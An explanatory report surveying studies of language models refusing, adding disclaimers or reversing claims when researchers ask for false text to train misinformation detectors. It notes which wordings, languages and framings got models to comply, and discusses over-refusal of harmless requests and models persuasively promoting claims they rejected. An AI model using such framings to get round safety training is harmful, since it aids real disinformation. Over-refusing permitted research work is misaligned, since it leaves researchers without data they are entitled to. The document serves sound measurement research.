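# When language models refuse to write false text for misinformation-detection research

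## Why researchers generate false text, and what a refusal is

Misinformation detection programs label text as true or false. They learn from examples, and researchers now get many of these by asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write fake news articles, rumours or altered claims. But developers train most current models to decline harmful requests, and a request for a convincing lie about vaccines looks harmful even when a researcher sends it. So the model sometimes declines, adds a warning, or writes the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

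*Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by a University of Southern California team to build a program that reads a false claim and a tweet and decides whether the tweet supports the claim, opposes it or does neither. In their largest setting, they had 5,000 real claim–tweet pairs and planned to add four times as many, in some runs using tweets written by language models. All four models they tried refused some of the requests. Other failures were harder to spot. The team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, four times for a tweet backing the claim that boiled garlic cures the coronavirus. Three of the tweets backed it, but the fourth told readers to trust science over soup recipes.

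### What a detector is and how it learns

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Disinformation is the subset that someone spreads in order to deceive. A man who forwards the garlic cure to his family in good faith spreads misinformation, while a seller of garlic capsules who invented it spreads disinformation. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a program that reads only the text cannot tell them apart.

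In this report, a detector is a classifier that labels text as false or true. A machine-text detector labels text as written by a machine or by a person. Knowing who or what wrote a text is often not enough to tell whether it is false, because models write plenty of accurate text and people also write lies without using a model.

Most detectors start from an existing language model that turns text into numbers. Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, fed articles into one such model, RoBERTa, and added a small layer to classify each one. The training program computes a penalty of −log *p* for each labelled article, where *p* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The program adjusts the detector's parameters to lower the penalty and repeats this many times.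 Researchers then run the detector on labelled articles that were not in the training set and count its mistakes.

The detector learns whatever distinguishes the false articles from the true ones, even if it has nothing to do with truth. If the false articles happen to be shorter, the detector can rely on length. Anyone who generates false examples has to guard against this.

### Why real falsehoods are hard to collect

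Researchers generate false text because, although the internet has plenty of falsehoods, few have been checked and labelled. Researchers cannot label everything on an untrustworthy website as false, because such sites also publish true stories. Huang and McKeown read around 40 articles that spread false claims and found that more than half also contained accurate information. In those articles, all but one or two claims were factual. Somebody therefore has to check every claim in every article.

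Checking claims is slow because even one can require several rounds of searching, a comparison of sources and some expert knowledge, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VEX-Bench*. In their tests, verifying an article with an AI agent that searched the web cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2024) describes a method for making false summaries of trusted news articles, and gives the labour of manual annotation as its reason for using language models.

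Real examples also disappear. When Choi and colleagues tried to retrieve the tweets in two older COVID-19 datasets, they could get only 52 percent, because the rest no longer existed or belonged to protected accounts. The examples that survive may not be the kind researchers need. Of the 2,717 claim–tweet pairs the team lists from one of those datasets, only 103 support the false claim, and 2,551 take no side.

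A new event has no archive of examples, so labelled data were scarce in the early months of the pandemic, when a detector would have been most useful. Choi and colleagues imitated this scarcity by cutting their training set to as few as 100 pairs.

The last reason is that older collections contain few falsehoods written by machines. *Beyond speculation* (2025) reports a scan of existing datasets for machine-generated text, which in one of them flagged 3.27 percent of the fake items and 2.61 percent of the real ones. Such scans make errors, but training on that collection would still expose a detector to very little machine-written misinformation. In *VaxGuard*, Ahmad, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about research on vaccine rumours, which has mostly studied posts by people. This reason gets stronger as models produce a larger share of the world's false text, while the other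 reasons don't depend on propagandists using models.

### False text before refusals

Before chatbots, a researcher who wanted false text could pay writers. *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (Amjad, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition for detectors in Urdu, which had more than 100 million native speakers but no web services for checking news. The organisers were a small group without the time and money to find and verify existing fakes on the same subjects as their genuine articles, so they hired journalists from Pakistani news organisations to write them. Each journalist took genuine articles from a field he or she knew, such as health or sport, and wrote false versions of similar length. The organisers told the journalists to avoid patterns that would give the fakes away.

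This produced 550 fake articles to set beside 750 real ones, with 900 of the total used for training and 400 for testing. The best entry reached an F1 score of 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are really false with the share of false texts that the detector catches. The organisers didn't have to fact-check the fakes because they had commissioned them and knew the label in advance. Researchers who generate false text with a language model can skip fact-checking for the same reason.

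Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, had by then automated the writing. Their model, Grover, learned from 120 gigabytes of news. Like other language models it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that the probability of a whole text is a product of many small predictions:

*p*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Grover was new in treating an article as five fields: web domain, date, authors, headline and body. During training, the model learned to predict a random subset of each article's fields from the rest. A user could then supply a domain, a date and a false headline, and Grover would write the body, then invent an author, then write a better headline. Human raters scored the trustworthiness of propaganda articles at an average of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote them.

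Zellers and colleagues also turned Grover into a classifier. Given 5,000 Grover articles to learn from, it distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative. By the definitions above, this is a machine-text detector, because it would flag an accurate article written by Grover and pass a false one written by a person.

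Huang and McKeown wanted training data that would help detect disinformation written by people. They objected that earlier generators produced text that was almost entirely false and made no deliberate use of propaganda devices, whereas people who write disinformation often hide one false claim among true ones. They built their dataset, PropaNews, by source-based generation, which means altering an existing article to produce false text. A summarisation model scored each sentence of a genuine article for importance, and the program deleted the highest-scoring one. BART, a model that can fill gaps in text, wrote a replacement.

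A replacement might merely paraphrase the deleted sentence, and then the article would contain nothing false. The researchers therefore brought in another model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and trained BART with the reward

*r*(*y*′) = −*P*(*y*\* entails *y*′),

where *y*\* is the deleted sentence and *y*′ the new one. This cut the share of useless replacements from 7.8 to 3.2 percent, and a filter then screened for the rest. In 30 percent of the fakes they added an invented statement by an authority, and in another 30 percent they added emotive wording.

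A replacement sentence can be true even if it does not follow from the original, so crowd workers checked the replacements against trustworthy news, and the team kept only those the workers judged inaccurate. The finished set had 2,256 articles, about half of them fake. Detectors trained on it scored 3.6 to 7.7 points higher on human-written disinformation than detectors trained on earlier generated data. The best scored about 65, where guessing would score 50, so much of the gap between generated and real disinformation remained.

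Nobody had trained Grover or BART to refuse requests, so neither could. Models that follow plain-language instructions began to appear in late 2022. They made false articles far easier to obtain, because researchers could simply ask for them, but many were also trained to refuse some requests.

### Where a refusal comes from

Some refusals come from safety training, which changes the model itself. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers to risky requests, then has it answer many more and rewards the answers that fit the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI's earlier models learned to either answer or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, and their decisions were brittle. One model answered a technical question when it was worded neutrally but refused the same question when the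 wording sounded more suspicious.

For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a cautious partial answer can get a high one. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a safe general one, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A researcher who asks such a model for a false vaccine story might receive an explanation of how vaccine rumours work, which is no use as a training example. This example is an extrapolation, because the test topics that Yuan and colleagues list are crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data.

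The other source of refusals is a separate classifier that screens the request, the reply or both, and blocks what it classes as unsafe. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) attribute error messages and word-for-word repeated denials to such classifiers, and refusals in varied wording to the model's own training. They present this as an assumption. It is reasonable, although a trained model can also repeat a stock phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and a safety filter blocked 2 percent of the requests before the model replied.

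A screening model's list of categories heavily affects whether it catches a request for misinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) ran requests for false articles through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of screening models. In English, the successive versions flagged 4.2, 6.1 and 42.6 percent of the requests. The researchers attribute the jump mainly to a new category for defamation. A false claim about jobs or public health that defames nobody can still fit no category and pass as safe. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a rival screening tool that has a separate category for misinformation.

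Refusals that come from a model's training can vary from one attempt to the next, because the model samples its words at random. A team that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own computers encounters only this kind of refusal, unless it installs a screen.

### Refusals, disclaimers and reversed claims

Suppose a researcher asks for a post claiming that copper bracelets cure flu. The lines below are invented.

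| Outcome | What the model might write | Effect on the dataset if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't write a post that presents copper bracelets as a cure for flu." | A useless item in the "false" pile |
| Disclaimer | "One day with my copper bracelet and the flu was gone! (Note: this claim is untrue.)" | The detector learns to look for the note |
| Reversed claim | "Copper bracelets look lovely, but they won't cure your flu." | A true statement with the label "false" |

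The reversed claim, which Choi and colleagues call task flipping, does the most damage per item. It is fluent, on topic and the right length, but it violates the assumption that the request determines the label.

Researchers do not agree on names for these outcomes. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, count refusals and disclaimers separately. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for a reply that complies but carries a disclaimer or ethical remarks. Li and colleagues' category of partial compliance covers replies that complete a recognisable part of the task and leave the rest undone. They classify a reply by what the model did, even if it announced something else, because some models declare a refusal and then write the text anyway. A reversed claim therefore counts as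 non-compliance even though it does not state a refusal. Because of these differences, two studies of the same model can report different refusal rates even if both count correctly.

### What the text is for

How much a refusal affects the research depends on what the text is for. To train a detector, researchers need many varied examples in a style close to that of the text it will have to classify. *FACT-GPT* (2024) describes a training set with 3,675 synthetic COVID-19 tweets from each of three models, split equally between three labels. Real tweets are rarely so balanced. Some wrong labels are tolerable in training data. Researchers can also make up for refusals by sending more requests, unless the model keeps refusing the same subjects.

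A test set has to meet a stricter standard, because wrong labels lower a good detector's score. VaxGuard contains 60,000 short texts on three vaccines, 12,000 from each of five models, half of them misinformation and half accurate. Ahmad and colleagues had people review a tenth of the texts and corrected or dropped those that failed. Refusals can bias a test set without such a review revealing it. If a model writes the milder claims but refuses the most dangerous ones, the set will lack that model's versions of the dangerous claims, and detectors will not be tested on them.

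Other researchers want to know whether models will produce disinformation at all. Vykopal and colleagues asked ten models for articles on 20 false narratives and collected 1,200 texts. Khan and colleagues wrote 440 request templates in eight languages and filled them in for 195 countries. These studies need to give every model the same requests, in wording that an ordinary user might choose. They do not need usable articles, so a refusal that would leave a gap in a training set is a result they can record.

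## How often models have refused since 2023

Published refusal rates for requests to write false text range from 0 to 100 percent. In 2023, a team asked Vicuna, an open-weight model, for 120 articles promoting false stories, and it refused none. In 2026, another team asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 120 misleading articles, and it refused all of them. The two studies differed in their requests and their rules for counting refusals, as well as in the models they tested.

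### The models of 2023 and 2024

Developers have since released successors to all the models covered here, so these refusal rates are historical. They are still useful for comparison because two of the studies used two of the same models and some of the same false stories.

Vykopal and colleagues took their 20 false narratives from fact-checkers' reports, four each on COVID-19, other health topics, the war in Ukraine, US elections and regional matters. Each of the ten models received 120 requests for a news article, six per narrative. Three of the six gave only a one-line statement of the narrative, and the other three added a paragraph of background.

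Two members of the team read each text from seven of the models and recorded whether the model had refused, added a disclaimer or done neither. A note saying that an AI had written the text counted as a disclaimer, even if it did not call the text false. For three models added to the study late, the team used GPT-4 instead of human readers.

| Model | Refusals | Disclaimers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
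| Falcon | 35 | 11 | People |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 12 | People |
| GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie and Davinci), OPT-IML-Max, Vicuna | 0 each | 0 each | People |
| Llama 2 | 42 | 24 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | 0 | 3 | GPT-4 |

The last three rows are rough, because GPT-4 also reported 52 disclaimers in the Falcon texts where the human readers found 11.

Falcon, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute, refused 29 percent of the requests. ChatGPT nearly always wrote the article and sometimes attached a warning. The three versions of GPT-3 ranged from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. The largest wrote the best articles and supported the false narratives with the most new arguments, but it refused no more often than the smallest. This suggests that Falcon's and ChatGPT's refusals came from how their developers trained them rather than from their size.

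In a preliminary run in March 2023, ChatGPT refused or added a disclaimer in 25 of 120 texts, compared with 15 in the main experiment. Vykopal and colleagues believe that OpenAI changed the model between the two runs. That is plausible, but an unchanged model would produce a gap this wide by chance about one time in twelve. If the six texts on each narrative tend to come out alike, chance becomes a somewhat more plausible explanation.

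The researchers did not publish refusals by narrative, but they scored each text from 1 to 5 for how far it supported the narrative and how far it disputed it. The models most strongly disputed the claims that COVID-19 patients were paid actors, that vaccines cause autism and that aircraft spray toxic chemicals. They more readily supported the claims that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, cures COVID-19 and that PCR tests are dangerous. They also tended to support regional falsehoods, such as the claim that Nigerian voters could print their own voting cards. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little text about these stories for the models to refute them. The scores combine refusals with articles that argued against the claim, so they cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate for each narrative.

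In the second half of 2024, a group from the same institute repeated the exercise with newer models and six of the 20 narratives (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*). They asked six models for news articles, two thirds of them aimed at a particular audience such as students, parents or people in rural areas. Their dataset, PerDisNews, has 2,268 texts, 378 from each model. They counted refusals both by searching for typical refusal phrases and with an LLM judge, and the two methods agreed on 97 percent of the texts.

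In 2024, Gemma 2, a free open-weight model from Google, refused 65 percent of the requests according to the phrase search and 66 percent according to the judge. For the same requests, the two counts were 16 and 7 percent for Falcon, 4 and 5 percent for Llama 3.1, and 0 and 1 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo. Vicuna again refused nothing.

An LLM judge classed 266 of the PerDisNews texts as disputing the narrative, but most were refusals. When Zugecova and colleagues set those aside, only 20 texts remained, about one in a hundred of the articles that the models did write. Most of the 20 came from Falcon and Mistral.

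### Refusals to paraphrase existing examples

ChatGPT has refused even when researchers asked it only to reword existing text. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2023), in *Is ChatGPT the ultimate Data Augmentation Algorithm?*, used it to enlarge small training sets by rewording their examples. They tested this on five standard datasets, one of which contained real and fake news. ChatGPT "quite often" refused, especially with the fake news and with two sets of ironic tweets.

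The researchers link these refusals to occasional mentions of rape and sex in the texts. If they are right, the model was reacting to sensitive words and would presumably have refused an accurate court report containing the same ones. They give no count of the refusals, so the study adds nothing to the range of measured rates. They sent the examples in batches, and when ChatGPT refused a batch, they had to find the offending example by hand, remove it and resend the rest. In preliminary tests, leaving out the refused batches made the enlarged training set markedly less useful.

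Starting from 20 labelled news items, a classifier reached 53.3 percent accuracy without extra data, 54.9 percent with ChatGPT's paraphrases, and 57.2 percent with variants from BART, the gap-filling model that cannot refuse. The scores varied by 1.5 points or more from run to run, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but ChatGPT showed no advantage on this dataset that would justify the extra work.

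### Small models in 2025

Small models suit this research because they run on an ordinary computer at little cost and nobody can change them from outside. McCutcheon and Brogly (2025), in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, asked 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for 1,000 absurd fake headlines and 1,000 believable ones each. A program that searched the replies for refusal phrases found 19 refusals in 28,000 replies, or about one in 1,500.

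| Model | Refusals, absurd headlines | Refusals, believable headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 10 | 0 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1 | 0 |
| SmolLM, 1.7B | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Phi-3 14B, Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 14B, Granite 3.3 (2B and 8B) | 0 each | 0 each |

(The B stands for billions of parameters.)

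The models refused absurd headlines more often than believable ones, even though believable ones could do more harm, because of a single model, Llama 3.2 3B. It made ten of the fifteen refusals of absurd headlines. Without it, the totals are five refusals for absurd headlines and four for believable ones.

The requests gave these models little reason to refuse. The researchers named no topic, described the headlines as fictional and asked for only a dozen or so words. A model could comply by writing about an alien invasion or a town council voting to save water, and many did. The near-zero refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the same models would write a full article against a particular vaccine. Results for the Gemma family suggest that the difference may be large. Gemma 2 refused two thirds of the requests for articles on harmful narratives in 2024, whereas the two Gemma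 3 models refused none of 4,000 requests for headlines. Google may have relaxed the training between versions, but the change of task alone could explain the drop.

The program could also have missed refusals in unfamiliar wording, and McCutcheon and Brogly did not count disclaimers.

### Direct requests to frontier models in 2026

Huang and colleagues gave much more pointed requests to seven frontier models (those near the top of the market). They drew 60 topics from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026, ten each in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. For every topic, they asked each model to invent a misleading article and, separately, to turn a real article into a misleading one. They phrased the requests in several ways. In the direct requests, they stated that the article should mislead and spread as widely as possible.

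On average, the models refused all but 31.9 percent of the direct requests for invented articles and all but 15.0 percent of those for misleading rewrites. Each single-model percentage below is based on 60 requests.

| Model | Developer | Invented articles not refused (%) | Misleading rewrites not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 78.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 63.3 | 18.3 |
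| Grok-4.1-Fast | xAI | 61.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Alibaba | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model behaved like the average. Three models mostly agreed to invent articles, and four mostly or always refused. On average, the models agreed to rewrite real articles less often than to invent new ones, but this was entirely due to DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Grok. Three of the other models refused rewrites slightly or considerably less often than inventions. Kimi refused every request to invent an article but distorted 17 real ones, more than any other model, while Grok invented 37 articles and distorted 4 real ones. A researcher who chose a model by its record on invented articles could therefore choose badly for a study that needs rewrites of real ones.

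When GPT-5.4 did not refuse to write false text, it often wrote something vague and mostly accurate instead. Huang and colleagues' fact-checking agent found support for 92.5 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4's 38 invented articles, compared with 17.0 percent for DeepSeek and 14.0 percent for Grok. GPT-5.4's articles also scored only 34.9 for containing checkable claims, while Grok's scored 98.6. An article can mislead by what it selects and leaves out, but labelling all 38 as false would have mislabelled many true statements. GPT-5.4's behaviour fits the training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which rewards a safe partial answer over a flat refusal, although Huang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

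Some refusals also came in the format requested for the articles. The researchers had asked for JSON, which divides a text into named fields such as headline and body. GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON for 57 of the 60 articles it was asked to invent, but only 38 replies were counted as non-refusals, so at least 19 refusals were valid JSON. The same subtraction gives at least 43 for its rewrites. A program that checked only for valid JSON would have added all of these refusals to the dataset.

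### False claims about things that do not exist

An October 2026 study with a different purpose produced almost no refusals. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how a false claim spreads among AI agents that exchange messages, keep memories and publish posts that other agents can find. In the main experiments, one of six agents was assigned to promote the claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. The promoter began each trial by writing a 200- to 300-word post supporting the claim.

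The researchers used 540 claims, all about invented things, such as a wristband from the electronics company Xiaomi and an extra member of a pop group. They counted a refusal when the promoter explicitly declined to write its opening post. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times (2.4 percent) and Claude Opus 5 three times (0.6 percent). The other eight models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Llama models and four sizes of Qwen3) never refused.

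The models were clearly willing to promote claims that they did not accept when asked. Yu and colleagues put each claim to each model on its own, with "accept", "reject" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 0.2 percent and Claude Opus 5 accepted 0.6 percent, but both then argued in public for nearly all the claims. Some of the remaining answers may have expressed doubt rather than disbelief. The researchers also used the same two models to draft candidate claims.

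### Why rates from the same year differ

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 120 direct requests in the study by Huang and colleagues, while Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 527 of 540 posts in the study by Yu and colleagues. These results do not show that Anthropic loosened its models, because the two studies requested false text on different subjects. Huang and colleagues chose subjects on which a false article could damage someone's health, savings or vote. Yu and colleagues drew theirs from eight areas, such as entertainment, shopping and mathematics, which did not include health or politics. A false post in their study could do much less harm; for example, a reader who believed the one about an imaginary wristband would waste a few minutes looking for it.

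The teams also worded their requests differently. Huang and colleagues said they wanted to mislead people. Yu and colleagues gave the model a role in an online discussion and asked it for a convincing post, without saying that the claim was false.

The two studies also counted refusals differently, which further widened the gap between their figures. Yu and colleagues recorded only explicit refusals of the opening post, so a vague or half-hearted post counted as compliance. In Huang and colleagues' results, the share of replies not refused never exceeds the share in valid JSON, which suggests that they counted badly formatted replies as refusals. The studies have no model in common, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the gap each difference explains.

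The underlying problem is that a refusal rate is an average over a particular set of requests. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a model refuses request *x*, its expected refusal rate on *n* requests is

*r* = (1/*n*) ∑ *p*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose a model always refuses to write false text about vaccines and never refuses to write it about wristbands. The same model will refuse 90 percent of the requests on a list with nine vaccine requests for every wristband request, and 10 percent if the proportions are reversed. Real models are less consistent, and *p*(*x*) depends on wording, country and language as well as subject.

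Falcon can be used to check this reasoning because a downloaded model does not change. It refused 29 percent of requests in 2023 and either 16 or 7 percent in 2024, depending on the counting method. The 2024 team used the same text-generation settings as the 2023 team and took its narratives from that team's study. However, it used fewer narratives, always supplied background, usually named an audience, and replaced human readers with automatic counts. The measured rate fell because of these changes and some chance variation, not because Falcon had become more compliant.

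Existing studies can't show whether models in general refuse more than they used to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in 2026, and no model did in the 2023 study by Vykopal and colleagues. But the 2023 requests never told a model that its article was meant to mislead, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Measuring a trend would require sending the same requests to each new generation of models and counting the replies the same way each time.

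Small samples add uncertainty even when the requests are the right ones. GPT-5.4 wrote 38 articles from 60 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of about 51 to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 60, but it might still invent a misleading article for one direct request in 20. If a model complies with a fraction *q* of such requests, the chance that it refuses 60 in a row is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which falls below 5 percent only when *q* exceeds about 0.049. The same calculation for the eight models that refused none of 540 posts puts their refusal rate below about 0.6 percent, though only for posts about things like imaginary wristbands. A team planning a dataset on vaccine rumours would learn more from a trial run of 60 of its own requests.

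## Which requests are refused: wording, subject, country and language

In 2023 ChatGPT refused 95 of 100 open requests for misinformation, but none of 100 requests to make an existing false passage more convincing. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, got these figures by trying seven kinds of request 100 times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and counting every reply that was not a refusal as a success.

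| What the request asked for | Did it say the result should be false or misleading? | Not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A news item on any subject | No | 100 |
| Misinformation on any subject | Yes | 5 |
| Misinformation of a given type in a given field | Yes | 9 |
| A paraphrase of a false passage | No | 100 |
| A more convincing version of a false passage | No | 100 |
| A news article expanding a false sentence | No | 100 |
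| A true passage altered to contain a given kind of error | Yes | 87 |

The request for a news item doesn't mention falsehood, but a model without current information can still invent names, dates and quotations in response. The gap between 5 and 9 percent is small enough to be chance, so naming a field and a type may have made no difference.

In the four kinds of request that always succeeded, the user never said that the result should be false. In three of them the user supplied the falsehood, so ChatGPT would have had to recognise it to object. Piedboeuf and Langlais, who paraphrased fake news with ChatGPT in the same year, were often refused, which they attributed to mentions of rape and sex. Chen and Shu's 100 percent success rate therefore applies to their passages, not to every false story.

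### Does the word "misinformation" cause the refusal?

Chen and Shu suggest that ChatGPT reacted to unsafe terms such as "misinformation". The results of their open requests fit this well. Their request for a news item and their first request for misinformation differ by only one noun, yet the success rate fell from 100 to 5 percent. But the noun also changes the task, so a model that fully understood both requests would have produced the same figures as one that merely looked for the word.

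ChatGPT complied with 87 of 100 requests to alter passages, even though those requests also contained the word "misinformation". Chen and Shu call this result surprising and leave it to future research.

Later experiments confirm that a single word can affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmful requests that models sometimes answered and added one unrelated harmful word to each. In eight open-weight models, adding a word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, could usually identify the unrelated word in a separate chat, but its refusals still rose. The researchers also added words to 20 harmless requests that this model almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest effect raised refusals by 37 percentage points, and in nearly all the refusals the model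 treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The words that raised refusals most were sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, which are very different from "misinformation".

Training may lead models to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models complied with more of these requests when the example refusals they learned from gave only a reason, with no statement of refusal. One possible explanation is that repeating the statement teaches a model to connect surface features of a request with refusing.

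Particular words are a poor guide to which requests a model will refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to three 2024 models while defending computer networks in a US college competition. The models refused 30.5 percent of the requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. The team then trained programs to predict refusals and scored each by the chance that it would rank a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program given only whether a request contained such words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The researchers conclude that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones overall, and that particular words matter because they increase the resemblance.

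If ChatGPT worked in the same way, the 87 percent is less puzzling. Much of each request was a true passage, and the instruction named an error such as an outdated or incomplete fact, so the whole may have looked more like an editing exercise than a request for propaganda. Chen and Shu never sent the same request with and without the word, so their data cannot show whether this is right.

### Altering a true article in 2026

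Three years later, however, the seven frontier models that Huang and colleagues tested refused direct requests for misleading rewrites of true articles more often, on average, than direct requests for invented articles.

Differences between the requests may explain much of the reversal. Chen and Shu asked for a particular kind of error, while Huang and colleagues asked for an article meant to mislead and spread. When they asked for a rewrite of a real report, the model also had to fill in a field explaining what it had changed and why, so complying meant describing how it had distorted the report.

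The models had also changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo altered passages far more readily than it invented misinformation, while GPT-5.4, a much later OpenAI model, did the reverse. Safety training may have taught GPT-5.4 to treat distorting a source as a harm in itself, but the few rewrites it produced hardly distorted anything. The fact-checking agent found support for 93.6 percent of their claims, only two percentage points less than for the original articles.

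Three of the seven models showed the opposite tendency. The two studies used different requests and different models, so they show only that neither kind of request is reliably easier.

### False claims that the request presents as true

Most people who want a false article for their own ends would not call it misinformation. The requests in GlobalLies, a dataset built by Khan and colleagues, ask for an article about some event or statement without mentioning that it is false.

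The research team started from claims that fact-checkers had found false in 2025. For each of eight regions (the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries), a team member from that region picked 50 to 60 claims that could do harm if they spread. The team turned each claim into a request and translated all 440 by hand into English, Arabic, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish, Farsi and Urdu. The most common subjects were internal politics (29 percent of the requests), the economy (14 percent) and health (8 percent).

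In the first experiment, the researchers sent every request in every language to GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A native speaker of each language read the replies and marked each one as compliance or refusal. On a trial sample of 100 replies, annotators agreed 97 percent of the time. The figures below are averages of the rates for the eight regions.

| Language of the request | Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article (%) | GPT-4o wrote the article (%) |
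|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 86 |
| Arabic | 92 | 92 |
| French | 79 | 94 |
| Igbo | 94 | 64 |
| Nepali | 99 | 91 |
| Turkish | 87 | 84 |
| Farsi | 89 | 89 |
| Urdu | 92 | 97 |

Llama and GPT-4o both wrote most of the requested articles in every language. For the same requests, the share Llama wrote varied by up to 20 percentage points between languages, and the share GPT-4o wrote varied by up to 33.

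Khan and colleagues write that models consistently wrote the requested articles least often in English, and they take this as a sign that safety training works best in the language with the most data. Their figures support this only in part. Llama was as reluctant in French as in English, and for claims about the United States it wrote 49 percent of the articles in French and 68 percent in English. GPT-4o was most reluctant in Igbo, which has much less text online than the other seven languages. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o tends to refuse when its knowledge is imperfect. If so, its low rate in Igbo reflects weak command of the language rather than good judgement about the claims.

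### The same claim about different countries

The first experiment cannot show whether a country's name affects refusals, because the claims differed from region to region. Averaged over the eight languages, Llama wrote 82 percent of the articles requested on American claims and 81 percent of those on Nigerian claims, and GPT-4o wrote a larger share of the American articles than of the Nigerian ones. These results do not match Khan and colleagues' statement that both models were most careful about the United States.

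The second experiment is better suited to the question. The researchers replaced the country, city, person or group in each request with a blank, then filled the blanks from a list of 6,867 names to adapt the same 440 claims to each of 195 countries. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 669,280 replies and also classified them. Its classifications of the earlier replies had matched the human labels 89.9 percent of the time.

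In English, Llama wrote 65.2 percent of the requested articles about Australia, 65.6 percent of those about the United States and 65.9 percent of those about the United Kingdom. It wrote 82.0 percent for Yemen, 82.1 percent for São Tomé and Príncipe and 83.3 percent for Eswatini. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 or 18 points, unless the judge misclassified replies about some countries much more often than others.

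The team compared these rates with the Human Development Index, a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The correlation was −0.355, so Llama tended to write more of the false articles about less developed countries. Such a correlation would very rarely arise by chance across 195 countries, but the index accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between them (r² = 0.126). On the fitted line, two countries half a point apart on the index, such as a very poor one and a very rich one, would differ by about 4 percentage points. The actual rates ranged from 63.4 to 83.3 percent.

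The pattern also depends on the language of the request. The correlation was strongest in French, at −0.42, and weaker but statistically significant in Turkish, Arabic and Igbo. It was close to zero in Nepali, Urdu and Farsi. A model that refuses requests about Switzerland more often than requests about Somalia in English may refuse both at similar rates in Nepali.

Khan and colleagues use the index as a rough proxy for how much of a model's training data is about a country. On this account, Llama detects a false claim about Britain because its training data contained a lot about Britain. They did not measure the training data for each country, and they found no significant relationship between compliance in each language and that language's share of a large web collection.

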